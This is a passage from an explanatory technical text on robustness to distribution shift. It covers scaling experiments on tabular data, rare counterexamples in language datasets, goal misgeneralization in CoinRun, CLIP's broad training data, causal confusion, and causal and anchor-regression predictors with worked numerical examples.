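| Financial market | 0.809 | 0.806 | 0.809 | 0.806 |
| Search results | 0.168 | 0.129 | 0.160 | 0.134 |
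| Bank fraud | 0.025 | 0.087 | 0.031 | 0.081 |
| Flight delay | 0.344 | 0.370 | 0.346 | 0.373 |

More data helped both methods on all eight tasks, but the gain on the financial task was only about 0.3% and came mostly before one million examples.

Rubachev and colleagues fitted these curves with the formula E(N) = a(N/10,000)^(−b) + c, where N is the number of training examples. Only the first term shrinks as N grows. For weather, b was about 0.18, so each doubling of the data reduced that term by about 12%. The constant c includes any error the shift adds permanently and ordinary randomness in the outcomes, and the formula can't separate the two.

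Better algorithms helped too. On the weather task, a version of TabPack, which trains 64 networks at once and combines a selection of them, reached an error of 1.424 with 640,000 examples, while LightGBM needed 2.56 million to reach 1.425. As the data grew, all the methods improved at about the same rate in most tasks, so the better ones generally kept their advantage.

### The choice of validation data

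The results above depend on how the researchers chose each model. Developers usually train many versions with different settings, save each one at several points during training, and keep the one that does best on a separate validation set. In these experiments, the validation set came from a later period than the training data, such as flights from 2023 for predicting flight delays.

Rubachev and colleagues trained 95,700 networks with between about 10,000 and 10 million parameters. When they selected and tested networks on examples from the training period, larger networks did better on almost all tasks, and their advantage grew with the amount of data. On the shifted validation and test sets, more data still helped, but larger networks brought little or no consistent gain. About 100,000 parameters were enough for the best result on most tasks.

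They then repeated the tuning for LightGBM and the neural network, using validation examples from the training period instead. With small training sets, this usually made little difference to OOD performance. From around a million examples, however, OOD performance with this tuning could get worse as the training set grew, even while ID performance kept improving. This was clearest with neural networks on weather, flight delays and cooking time. LightGBM mostly gained less from the extra data or got slightly worse.

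The two-detector example suggests why. With more training data, a large network can learn more relations that hold only in the training period. Using these relations improves its score on validation examples from that period, but lowers its score on later examples where the relations have changed. In the cow example, three labelled pictures from the target would be enough to choose the shape detector more than 99% of the time, however many training pictures had favoured the grass detector.

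The later validation set is therefore an extra source of information about the shift. The training algorithm never fits it, but it rules out candidate models, much as the cow on the beach ruled out functions. The main result is less favourable to plain extra data than it first appears, because millions of old examples helped reliably when the developers also had labelled examples from nearer the target. Selecting models for OOD performance also sometimes lowered ID performance.

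### Adding the validation data to the training data

Rubachev and colleagues tested something close to training on newer examples, using tabular foundation models. These models are pretrained on many other tables and make predictions from labelled examples supplied as context, without further changes to their weights.

In the main experiments, where the context held only training examples, recent models mostly improved with more of them. The error of TabPFN v3.5 on the weather task fell from 1.583 with 10,000 examples to 1.421 with 640,000. But in some cases performance improved at first and then worsened. The flight-delay score of the medium version of Kumo, another of these models, improved from 0.358 with 10,000 examples to 0.363 with 80,000, then fell to 0.351 with 640,000.

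The researchers also made the shifts more severe by restricting the training data. The weather models used only the latest 10% of the training examples, from late spring, and predicted July. The flight models used only data from March to December 2020, during the pandemic, and predicted delays in 2024. The cooking models used only the earliest quarter of their data. TabPFN v3.5 received 5,000 to 40,000 validation examples as part of its context, while a neural network used the same examples only for selection.

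The validation examples greatly improved TabPFN's predictions when there were few training examples, and using more validation examples helped more. But as the researchers added training examples from the restricted period, TabPFN's OOD performance eventually got worse on all three tasks. The neural network was generally more stable and improved with more training data, and the number of validation examples had little effect on its performance.

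A likely reason is that TabPFN couldn't directly identify which examples resembled the test data, so as old examples were added, they could outweigh the relevant ones. But the experiment changed both the type of model and how the validation data was used, so we can't tell from it which was responsible. Rubachev and colleagues suggest that neural networks might also benefit from a final round of training that includes the validation examples.

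### Limits of the study

The study covers only eight tasks, which the researchers describe as the minimum they considered sufficient. They used the same validation sets, of 34,000 to 600,000 examples, at every training size. With 10,000 training examples, they therefore had several times as much labelled data for selecting models as for training them, which would be an odd choice in practice. They also avoided directly comparing foundation models with the other methods, because the foundation models couldn't yet handle ten million examples without additional techniques.

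The decline at large sizes resembles what Sanyal and colleagues predict, but nobody has shown that noisy labels caused it. The same curves could come from relations that held in the training period but later changed, and cleaner labels wouldn't fix that. Selecting a model on validation data also has a limit, because in seven of the tasks the validation period comes shortly before the test period and has probably undergone part of the same shift. A developer who selected a flight-delay model on data from 2019 would not have had that advantage in the spring of 2020.

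## When does more varied data remove the bad functions?

A training example removes a leftover function only if that function gets the example wrong. Varied data can therefore improve robustness if it includes examples that break the correlation between the spurious feature and the label, such as the cow on a beach.

An ordinary data source may already contain a few counterexamples. If one training picture in 1,000 shows a cow on a beach, a sample of 100 pictures has a 90% chance of including none, but a sample of 5,000 has a more than 99% chance of including at least one. More data from the same source then helps if the model has to fit every picture, but real training rarely requires a perfect fit. The share of counterexamples can therefore matter as well as their number. The grass detector is still right on 99.9% of these pictures, so training that allows an error rate of 0.1% could keep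 it however many pictures it uses.

### Rare counterexamples in language data

*An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) reports 727 counterexamples among the 393,000 training examples in MNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence implies another. In each, the first sentence contains every word of the second but doesn't imply it. A model that got all 727 wrong would lose less than 0.2 percentage points of training accuracy.

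Accuracy on HANS, the test set in which word overlap is misleading, depended heavily on these few examples. As the researchers removed more of the non-implying pairs, starting with those that shared the most words, accuracy fell until most models were close to guessing. Removing the same number of random examples made no difference.

They also studied QQP, a set of 364,000 question pairs, where the task is to decide whether the two questions mean the same thing. The matching test set, PAWS, contains pairs with nearly the same words but often different meanings. QQP has only 247 training pairs with identical words and different meanings. RoBERTa uses the same design as BERT, with about ten times as much pretraining text. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

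| Model | MNLI (ID) | HANS | QQP (ID) | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT without pretraining | 67.9 | 49.9 | 83.0 | 40.6 |
| BERT, base size | 84.5 | 62.5 | 90.8 | 36.1 |
| BERT, large | 86.2 | 71.4 | 91.3 | 40.1 |
| RoBERTa, base size | 87.4 | 74.1 | 91.5 | 42.6 |
| RoBERTa, large | 89.1 | 77.1 | 89.0 | 39.5 |

Larger models and more pretraining text clearly helped on HANS. But the gain depended on the 727 counterexamples in MNLI, so pretraining seems to have made the models better at learning from a few counterexamples, rather than teaching them in advance to ignore word overlap. The model without pretraining had the same counterexamples and learned nothing useful from them.

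On PAWS, pretraining brought almost no gain. To find out why, Tu and colleagues fine-tuned models on up to 11,990 examples each of HANS and PAWS. All the models quickly reached 100% on HANS but struggled to reach 90% on PAWS, even with the full set. HANS sentences come from a few templates, while PAWS sentences are more than twice as long on average and can differ in subtle ways, such as whether something is classy if you're poor and trashy if you're rich, or the reverse. So the number of counterexamples a model needs depends on how hard the correct rule is to learn.

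Longer training also improved accuracy on HANS, which kept rising until about the tenth pass through the data, while accuracy on ordinary MNLI examples stopped improving after about the third. A developer who stopped training when ID accuracy levelled off would have lost much of the benefit. Training for longer conflicts with Sanyal and colleagues' finding that fitting every training label can hurt. Rare counterexamples and wrong labels both contradict the pattern in the rest of the data, so they are hard to tell apart during training. Fitting these exceptions should help if their labels are mostly right, but may hurt if they aren't.

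Developers can also add counterexamples deliberately, for instance by editing a sentence just enough to change its label, but they usually need to know about the shortcut to do this. Tu and colleagues tried a more general approach, training on several related datasets at once. This improved accuracy on the challenging examples without lowering ID accuracy, mainly because the models generalised better from the few counterexamples they had.

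### The coin at the end of the level

The same problem arises in reinforcement learning, where a program called an agent learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts on the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. They trained it on 100,000 automatically generated levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end.

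When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end. They call this "goal misgeneralization", because the agent keeps its skills but pursues the wrong goal. In one test they made the wall at the end of the level permeable, and the agent ran through it in all 114 cases where it got that far, which suggests it had learned to move right.

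The 100,000 levels varied a great deal in layout, but this didn't help, because moving right earned the reward in every level. Photos of cows at dusk and in fog would have the same problem if the cows were always on grass.

An agent that ignores the coin will still collect it sometimes. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent collected the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline that only moved and jumped to the right. This small advantage may have come from avoiding monsters and lava rather than from seeking the coin.

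Langosco and colleagues then placed the coin randomly in some of the training levels. With random coins in 2% of levels, the agent missed the coin far less often (apparently about a third as often), and larger shares reduced the failures further. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) instead trained an agent with coins placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level, and it learned to collect them anywhere in the level. The counterexamples therefore only had to make running right fail often enough, and didn't have to cover the whole test distribution.

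Other shortcuts were harder to remove. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent in mazes where a piece of cheese always lay in the top right corner. As they gradually enlarged the region where the cheese could appear, the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

### How many counterexamples are enough?

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves that training can return an agent with the wrong goal when too few training levels distinguish that goal from the right one. Suppose an agent can score between 0 and 1 on each level, and the two goals lead to different behaviour in a share α of the training levels. An agent that pursues the wrong goal perfectly loses at most 1 on each of these levels and nothing on the others, so its average score is within α of the best possible. If training accepts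 any agent within ε of the best, and α is no larger than ε, it may return this one. The theorem shows only that this can happen, since it doesn't model which agent training would prefer.

They tested this in three small maze games, with counterexamples making up 0.001% to 10% of the levels. In one game the cheese was usually in a corner, and in another it usually lay on a dish. In the third, the agent collected keys to open chests, and a shortage of keys during training could teach it to value the keys themselves. Ordinary training on a fixed mixture of levels needed about 10% counterexamples to succeed in the corner and key games, but only about 1% in the dish game. The 2% that worked in CoinRun would therefore not be enough in every game.

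Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried choosing the levels during training. Their methods favour levels with high "regret", the difference between the best possible score and the agent's score. An agent that always heads for the corner has high regret on levels where the cheese is somewhere else, so training concentrates on those levels without anyone identifying the shortcut. In the corner game, all of these methods worked when 1% of levels were counterexamples. The strongest method, which also edits levels and is given the best possible score on each, worked in all three games at every share above zero that was tested, down to one level in 100,000.

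In practice, the methods have to estimate the best possible score, and one method did worse than ordinary training in the key game when it used estimated scores. The methods also need a simulator or another source of new levels, and a reward that is correct even in unusual levels. When the original mixture contained no counterexamples, the level-editing method succeeded only if its edits could create some.

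### Broad collections of images

For photographs, the evidence for varied data comes from much larger experiments. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 models under 213 conditions, including artificial changes such as blur and natural shifts such as newly collected photographs. Most techniques for improving robustness did little or nothing on the natural shifts. The main exception was training on larger and more varied datasets, which helped in several cases, though most of the loss in accuracy remained.

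A year later OpenAI released CLIP, a model that learns to match images from the web with their captions. It lost much less accuracy on unusual images than earlier models. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) compared several possible reasons, including training set size, captions and the training objective. They concluded that the variety of the training images explained most of the gain and that the other factors contributed little or nothing.

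This left open whether CLIP could handle new kinds of images or had simply seen those kinds before. Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed training images that closely resembled the test images, and CLIP still generalised well. But *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) points out that this wasn't enough, because removing near-copies of a test sketch leaves thousands of other sketches in the training set, and the model can learn from them what sketches look like.

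The researchers therefore built LAION-Natural, a training set of natural images only. CLIP models trained on it did significantly worse on renditions, such as drawings and paintings. The researchers concluded that CLIP had earlier done well on supposedly new domains because it had seen them in training. Models trained on one domain still generalised somewhat to the other.

This is compatible with Fang and colleagues' result. Broad data made CLIP more robust because the web already contained the equivalent of cows on beaches. Whether CLIP learned to classify drawings from other drawings doesn't matter to someone who just wants drawings classified, but it matters a great deal to someone with images from a new kind of medical scanner, because the web may contain nothing similar.

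### More places or more examples from each place?

Developers who collect their own data can choose between visiting more places and recording more in each. In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2024) studied this choice with robots that learn tasks such as pouring water by imitating human demonstrations. Performance in new surroundings rose roughly as a power law with the number of training environments and objects. Extra demonstrations in the same environment with the same object soon stopped helping much. Four people who spread their effort across environments collected enough data in one afternoon for the robots to succeed about 90% of the time on two tasks, in new places and with new objects.

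A new kitchen changes the lighting, the table and the background all at once, so a demonstration there can break many correlations that a hundredth demonstration in an old kitchen would mostly repeat.

But data from a new place can also introduce a correlation. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained models to detect diseases in chest X-rays, using different combinations of four datasets. In 43% of the settings they tried, adding data from a second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy (accuracy on the group of patients for whom the model does worst) across both hospitals. This happened even though the extra data made the training distribution more similar to the test distribution.

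Suppose 10% of patients at hospital A and 50% at hospital B have a disease, and each hospital's scanner leaves its own faint mark on images. Within one hospital, every image has the same mark, so the mark can't help predict who has the disease. But if we pool equal numbers of patients from both hospitals, an image with B's mark is five times as likely to show the disease as one with A's. A model that uses the mark will tend to miss the disease in patients from A and wrongly detect it in healthy patients from B.

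In the robot study, how to pour water doesn't depend much on the kitchen, but in the X-ray study, the disease rate did depend on the hospital. Balancing the disease rates across hospitals before pooling the X-ray images would remove the correlation between hospital and disease, provided someone recorded which hospital each image came from.

### Causal confusion in passive data

Some AI safety researchers argue that even very large and varied datasets may not be enough if people collect them passively, by recording what happens without intervening. They worry that a model trained on such data will be "causally confused", meaning that it is wrong about what causes what.

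Their example is about ice cream. Suppose people who wear shorts buy ice cream 90% of the time on sunny days and 25% of the time on other days, and the model sees the shorts but not the weather. If s is the share of shorts-wearing days that are sunny, then

P(ice cream | shorts) = 0.9s + 0.25(1 − s)

The right prediction is 83.5% in a place where s is 0.9 and 57.5% in a place where s is 0.5. A model that learns from equal numbers of shorts-wearers from each place will predict the average, 70.5%, which is wrong in both. Adding more data from either place only moves that average.

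This problem is worse than the cow on the beach, where one function was right everywhere and a counterexample could help the learner find it. No function of the input available here gives the right probability in both places, so counterexamples can't lead the learner to one. The model needs the weather as an additional input, or at least the place each example came from.

The argument's second step is that accurate predictions can still lead to bad decisions. Someone who wants to sell ice cream might notice that shorts predict sales and start handing out shorts, which wouldn't work. A model that captured how little shorts affect the desire for ice cream would help the seller avoid this mistake, even if it predicted sales less accurately. Developers train models on passively collected records but increasingly use them to act, and those actions can create situations that the records don't contain.

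The researchers consider this a plausible risk but don't claim to prove that scaling will fail. They think it is more likely to stop models from reasoning with human concepts than from being highly competent. The most important uncertainty, in their view, is whether fine-tuning can repair the confusion.

### Can text or interaction fill the gap?

One reply is that a large model is trained on data about much more than shorts. If the text mentions sunscreen or a heatwave, the model can infer the weather and learn separate rates for sunny and cloudy days. Broader data then helps by revealing variables that a narrower dataset would hide. The proponents answer that without experiments or labels for each place, we can't tell whether the model has inferred the right hidden variable. This objection seems stronger for decisions than for predictions, because a good stand-in for the weather is enough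 to predict sales.

Another reply is that text also describes interventions. People write about clinical trials, failed repairs and the difference between correlation and causation, and most people learn science by reading about other people's experiments. A language model could do the same. Sceptics accept that models will learn to talk about causes this way, but doubt that they will reliably use this knowledge in their reasoning.

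Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested a version of this in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*. They trained agents to imitate an expert that first experimented and then used what it had found. At test time, the agents could discover and use causal links that never appeared in training. Language models could also pick up such strategies from a few worked examples with explanations. So passive learning can be enough when the records include experiments. The result is weaker evidence about records that contain none. The theorem that sufficiently robust agents must have learned a causal model also doesn't specify what data they need.

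Optimists also expect a modest amount of interactive fine-tuning to correct pretraining's errors. Proponents of the argument object that if fine-tuning only continues the same kind of prediction on newer records, the model will learn the new place's spurious correlations. Learning from the results of its own actions is different, because a model that recommended shorts would receive data showing that sales didn't rise.

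CoinRun shows a limit to this remedy, because its agent learned entirely by acting. Every training level had the coin at the end, so nothing the agent did could reveal that reaching the end without a coin was worthless. Interaction corrects a mistake only if the agent reaches situations where the mistake lowers its reward. This has become more important since 2022, because developers now use much more reinforcement learning to train language models, and the design of the tasks determines which situations a model can reach.

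### New combinations of familiar parts

Another example in the argument about causal confusion is DALL-E 2, an image generator from 2022. When asked for a green stop sign in a field of red flowers, it tended to draw a red sign. Nearly all stop signs in its training images were presumably red, but the training of CLIP, a model DALL-E 2 relied on, may also have contributed. CLIP learned to tell an image's own caption from captions randomly paired with it, which usually described something completely different. It could reject a caption about a shark without identifying which object in the image was green. Captions that swapped the two colours would have been counterexamples to a function that ignored which object was which colour, but random pairing almost never produces them.

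No dataset can contain every combination of familiar things, so it matters how many combinations a model needs to see. Suppose there are ten animals and ten backgrounds, and the correct score for each picture is the sum of one number for the animal and one for the background. A learner that makes no assumptions has to see all 100 combinations, while one that assumes the score is such a sum needs only 19, if those 19 link all the animals and backgrounds. But if each animal appears only on its own background, even the second learner can't separate the animal's number from the background's, however many pictures it gets.

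Experiments from 2025 broadly support this. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh found that success on new combinations depended on the variety of combinations in training rather than the amount of data (*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*). With enough variety, models learned to represent a combination as the sum of the representations of its parts, and the researchers proved that such representations allow perfect generalisation from few combinations. Large pretrained models, including CLIP, did better than chance but were far from perfect.

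In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, Redhardt, Akram and Schug reached a more optimistic conclusion. Scaling up data and model size was enough for standard networks to learn to handle new combinations, but only if the training tasks covered the range of possible tasks sufficiently well. The two studies differ mainly in emphasis, since both found that coverage was essential. Without it, whether a model succeeds can depend on chance, as it did for Yang and Park's models, which never trained on examples that mixed the two groups of cities.

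Coverage also gets harder as the number of attributes grows. Six attributes with ten values each make a million combinations. If their effects simply add up, 55 well-chosen examples determine the rest. If two attributes interact, 55 examples are too few, and the learner could fit all 55 perfectly without any sign that more were needed.

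## How does a causal assumption rule out functions, and what does it cost?

Varied data can rule out a bad function only if it includes the right counterexample, but an assumption can rule the function out without one, as the assumption that the background is irrelevant did in the cow example. Causal models let us state such assumptions exactly and work out which distribution shifts they protect against.

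### Structural causal models

A structural causal model has one equation for each variable. Schölkopf and colleagues write it as

Xᵢ := fᵢ(PAᵢ, Uᵢ)

where PAᵢ stands for the variables that directly cause Xᵢ (its "parents") and Uᵢ is noise. The sign := means that the right-hand side produces the left-hand side, so we can't rearrange the equation like an ordinary one. No variable may cause itself, even indirectly, and the noise terms must be independent of one another. If two of them were correlated, the model would be missing some common cause.

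An intervention changes one or more of the equations and leaves the rest unchanged. A hard intervention sets a variable to a fixed value, while a soft one changes its function or its noise. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen give the example of two genes that are equally correlated with a trait. Gene A causes the trait, but gene B only shares a cause with it. Switching off gene A reduces the trait, while switching off gene B doesn't affect it. A statistical model of the original measurements can't predict this difference, because it describes only the distribution before the intervention. As with the students' study time and grades, more records of the same kind can't show which gene causes the trait without further assumptions.

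### Independent mechanisms

A variable's "mechanism" is its distribution given its direct causes. According to the principle of independent causal mechanisms, mechanisms don't influence or carry information about one another. We can then treat a distribution shift as an intervention on some mechanisms, even if nobody intended it, and expect the others to stay the same. Schölkopf and colleagues add the hypothesis that small shifts usually change only a few mechanisms.

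They illustrate this with weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The stations' altitudes differ between the two countries, so the joint distribution of altitude and temperature differs too. But altitude affects temperature through the same physics in both, so a model that predicts temperature from altitude should transfer from one country to the other.

Now suppose that x₁ causes the label y, and y causes x₂. Up to a constant, the probability of a label given both inputs is

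p(y | x₁, x₂) ∝ p(y | x₁) · p(x₂ | y)

The first factor is the label's mechanism, which doesn't change when we intervene on x₁ or x₂. The second factor is the mechanism of x₂, and a model that uses x₂ depends on it, so an intervention on x₂ can make the model less accurate. In *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, Bühlmann (2018) calls the proof that the relation between causes and label stays the same under such interventions "trivial", and traces the idea to the economist Trygve Haavelmo in 1943.

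### A worked example

Let X₁ be a patient's exposure to something that causes a disease, Y the severity of the disease, and X₂ the result of a test for it:

Y = X₁ + u

X₂ = cY + e

Here X₁, u and e are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The number c describes how the test responds to the disease, and it equals 1 in the training data. Another hospital might use a more sensitive test, with a higher c, or one with a reversed scale, with a negative c.

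Exposure differs from severity by u, and the test result differs from severity by e. These errors are equally large on average, so the best prediction from both inputs is their average. With enough training data, ordinary regression converges to (X₁ + X₂)/2, which has a mean squared error of 0.5. The causal predictor uses only X₁ and has a mean squared error of 1.

If c then changes, the causal predictor's error stays at 1, because the test result doesn't enter into it. The error of the predictor with both inputs becomes

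[(1 − c)² + (2 − c)² + 1] / 4 = 1.5 − 1.5c + 0.5c²

The last column of the table gives the lowest error anyone could reach with both inputs if they knew the new value of c.

| c after the shift | Both inputs | Causal predictor | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 1 (as in training) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.1 |

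The predictor with both inputs is more accurate whenever c lies between about 0.38 and 2.62. The causal assumption therefore reduces accuracy both on the training distribution and under fairly large shifts. When c is −1, the test is as informative as it was in training, but the regression gives it a weight with the wrong sign. A few labelled patients from the new hospital might be enough to reveal this error.

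More training data doesn't change any of these limits. As with the two imperfect cow detectors, a larger sample only makes the learner more likely to choose the less robust predictor.

In this example, the causal predictor is more robust to changes in the test distribution but less data-efficient, even though it has fewer weights to estimate. If the noise is normally distributed, ordinary regression with both inputs has an average in-distribution error of about 0.83 after six training examples, while the causal predictor's error can't get below 1 with any number of examples.

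Which predictor does better on average depends on how much c varies between hospitals. If c has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of s, the average error with both inputs is 0.5 + 0.5s², so the causal predictor has the lower average error once s exceeds 1. *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2015) proves a similar result for regression on pooled data from several training environments. Using all the inputs never does better on average than using only the stable ones when the coefficient varies around zero, and does worse when it varies around another value by a large enough amount.

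### The same trade-off in a simulation

Pichler and Hartig (2023), in *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?*, found this pattern with more flexible models. They simulated an observational study of lung cancer and trained random forests, boosted trees and neural networks on it. They trained each model once with smoking, diet and lung volume as inputs, and once without lung volume. In the simulation, lung volume was a common effect of other variables, so including it distorted the apparent effect of smoking.

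The models with all three inputs predicted better on new data from the same study. The researchers then simulated a randomised trial, whose selection of participants removed some of the correlations in the original study. The models without lung volume did better in this simulated trial.

But leaving out the wrong input wasn't always enough. In a separate test, two inputs had a correlation of 0.9 and only one of them affected the outcome. Random forests attributed part of the effect to the other input. A neural network trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, made a similar mistake, while a plain neural network attributed almost none of the effect to that input. So a model with a sound choice of inputs can still learn the wrong relation between them, which matters if their correlation later changes.

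### The worst-case guarantee

The causal predictor has a lower maximum error than any other predictor in the example. If c = 0, the test result is pure noise and the exposure is the only useful input, so every predictor has an error of at least 1. The causal predictor has an error of exactly 1 whatever happens to the test. By contrast, the error of the predictor that uses both inputs has no upper limit and is 36.5 at c = 10.

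Bühlmann states the general result for linear models:

causal coefficients = argmin_b max_{e ∈ F} E[(Yᵉ − Xᵉb)²]

Here b is a set of weights on the inputs, e is an environment, such as one hospital, and F is the set of environments the model might face. The formula picks the weights whose worst error across F is smallest. These are the weights in the label's own equation if F contains every environment that neither acts directly on the label nor changes how the inputs produce it. These environments may change the inputs by any amount.

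The version by Rojas-Carulla and colleagues applies to any "invariant set", meaning a set of inputs, causal or not, whose relation to the label is the same in every training environment and in the target. Regression on such a set minimises the worst error over all target distributions that preserve this relation. The label's causes form an invariant set if the model has no hidden common causes and no intervention changes the label's equation.

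Other invariant sets may predict better than the causes alone. If every hospital uses the same test and only the patients' exposure varies, exposure and test result together are an invariant set. With both inputs, the error stays at 0.5 however much exposure changes, and dropping the test would double the error for no benefit. *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (2021) argues that even inputs whose mechanisms change can contribute some stable information, so a predictor that uses only causes may discard more information than it needs to.

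Developers can check for invariance across the training environments, but they have to assume it will hold in the target, which Rojas-Carulla and colleagues call a strong assumption.

The example also relies on linearity. Suppose the training patients had exposures between −2 and 2 and the new ones have exposures around 10. In the example, a straight line fitted to the first group is also correct for the second. A flexible network that used only exposure could fit the same training data and still be wrong at 10, because the causal assumption determines which inputs it may use but not the shape of the function outside the training range.

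### When the label's mechanism changes

The guarantee fails if the label's own equation changes. Suppose a vaccine weakens or reverses the relation between exposure and disease, while the test keeps working as before. The label is now Y = aX₁ + u, where a was 1 in training. The causal predictor's error is then 1 + (a − 1)², and the error of the predictor that uses both inputs is 0.5 + (a − 1)²/4. At a = −1, these errors are 5 and 1.5.

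The predictor with both inputs is better here for every value of a. The test result depends on the disease, so it partly corrects a prediction based on an outdated link between exposure and disease. Using an effect of the label as an input is risky when that effect's own mechanism may change, but it helps when the label's mechanism changes.

### When a hidden cause shifts

Hidden common causes create a different problem. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, give an example that we can simplify and apply to an ice cream stall. Let X be the number of visitors to a park, Y the stall's sales and H the warmth of the day, which the model doesn't see:

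X = H + v

Y = X + 2H + u

The three sources of variation, H, v and u, are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. One more visitor causes one more unit of sales, so the causal predictor is X. Ordinary regression converges to 2X, because a crowded park also suggests a warm day. The training error is 5 for the causal predictor and 3 for the regression.

If a festival adds t visitors without changing the weather, the causal predictor's error stays at 5 and the regression's rises to 3 + t², so the causal predictor has the lower error once t exceeds about 1.4. But if the days become warmer by t, the causal predictor's error rises to 5 + 4t² and the regression's only to 3 + t². For t = 2, that is 21 for the causal predictor and 7 for the regression.

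So knowing the exact effect of visitors on the stall's sales doesn't protect predictions of those sales against a change in the weather. In a similar example from Rothenhäusler and colleagues, predictions using the true causal effect were less accurate than those from ordinary regression at every size of shift in the hidden cause.

### Anchor regression

The causal predictor protects against arbitrarily large interventions on the inputs. Rothenhäusler and colleagues point out that real shifts are rarely that large, so they propose anchor regression, which protects against shifts up to a chosen size.

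The method needs an "anchor", a variable A that affects the others but that none of them affects, such as the laboratory or period each example came from. It splits every prediction error into a part that a linear function of the anchor can predict and a remainder. If the anchor is a group label, the first part is just the average error in each group. The method then chooses the weights b that minimise

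E[(remainder)²] + γ · E[(part predictable from A)²]

With γ = 1, this is ordinary regression. Larger values of γ penalise predictors whose average error differs between groups, and γ = 0 ignores those differences.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that, for linear models, this quantity equals the worst error over a set of shifts. These shifts have the same directions as those the anchor produced in training and are up to about √γ times as large. The result holds even if the anchor acts directly on the label or on hidden causes.

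We can add an anchor to the disease example by supposing that half of the training tests came from a laboratory that reads one unit too high and half from another that reads one unit too low. The model gets no information about which laboratory will run a future test. The table shows the error if later readings are correct, or off by 2 or 4 units in either direction.

| γ | Weight on exposure | Weight on test | No shift | Shift of 2 | Shift of 4 |
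|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 4.50 |
| 1 (ordinary regression) | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 2.33 |
| 4 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 1.17 |
| Very large | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With γ = 4, the model keeps some of the test's benefit and has the smallest worst-case error for shifts of up to 2 units. As γ grows, the model approaches the causal predictor.

In the park example, a larger γ instead moves the weight on visitors away from their true effect of 1. Suppose half of the training days fell in a warm season, which raised warmth by one unit, and half in a cool season, which lowered it by one unit. Ordinary regression gives visitors a weight of 2.33, and anchor regression with season as the anchor and γ = 5 gives them 2.71. If later days are 2 units warmer than average, the error is about 5.0 for ordinary regression, 4.3 for anchor regression and 21 for the causal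 predictor. A weight that is more robust to a shift can therefore be further from the causal effect.

The calculation only requires multiplying by √γ the part of the data that the anchor explains, then running ordinary regression on the result. Rothenhäusler and colleagues interpret the altered data as artificial data from stronger interventions, so the assumption effectively supplies varied examples that nobody collected.

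A developer still has to choose γ. Bühlmann suggests deciding in advance how large a shift to expect, or holding out some environments for testing. If all the variables are normally distributed, γ also has an interpretation that needs no causal model. For example, a value of about 3.84 minimises the 95th percentile of the expected squared error across values of the anchor.

The guarantee covers additive shifts, such as a laboratory whose readings are too high, but not changes in the equations themselves, such as reversing the test's scale (c = −1). After that reversal, the model with γ = 4 would have an error of 1.5, much lower than 3.5 but higher than the causal predictor's 1.

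The shifts also have to resemble those in the training data. If the laboratories differed only in how they ran this test, training on their data does not protect against a shift in some other measurement. *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (2025) studies such new shifts, for which the training data do not determine the worst-case error.

*Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (2025) introduces a nonlinear version of anchor regression based on decision trees, and *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts* (2026) adapts it to rare shifts.

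### Predicting causes from effects

The causal predictor needs inputs that cause the label, but many machine learning tasks have none. In *Generalization in anti-causal learning*, Kilbertus, Parascandolo and Schölkopf (2018) give the example of handwritten digits. A person's intention to write a 7 causes the marks on the paper. A model that reads the digit has to infer the cause from its effect, which they call "anti-causal" prediction.

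The weather stations show why this direction is less stable. Suppose temperature falls by 6 °C per kilometre of altitude from an average of 15 °C at sea level, and varies randomly around that line with a standard deviation of 3 °C. The average altitude of the stations is 500 metres in one country and 1,500 metres in another, with a standard deviation of 500 metres in both, and all the distributions are normal. The best prediction of temperature from altitude is the same in both countries. But a station with an average temperature of 9 °C has an expected altitude of 750 metres in the first country and 1,250 metres in the second. A model trained to predict altitude in the first country would give predictions that are 500 metres too low, on average, at every temperature in the second.

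The mechanism linking altitude to temperature hasn't changed here. The relation from effect to cause can still change, because it also depends on how common each cause is. This is the label shift described earlier. If altitude affects temperature in the same way in both countries, we can infer the second country's average altitude from its average temperature of 6 °C, and correct the predictions without any labelled stations there. Assuming a stable mechanism therefore makes unlabelled data useful, whereas in the cow example they couldn't eliminate any of the 16 functions.

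In photographs, the inputs are largely effects of the objects photographed, such as a cow's shape, so a model that used only the label's causes would have almost no inputs left. The causal argument for using shape assumes that cows produce the same shape on grass and on beaches, whereas their association with grass depends on where people photograph them. Because this argument relies on a stable effect rather than a cause, the worst-case guarantee for models that use the label's causes doesn't directly apply.

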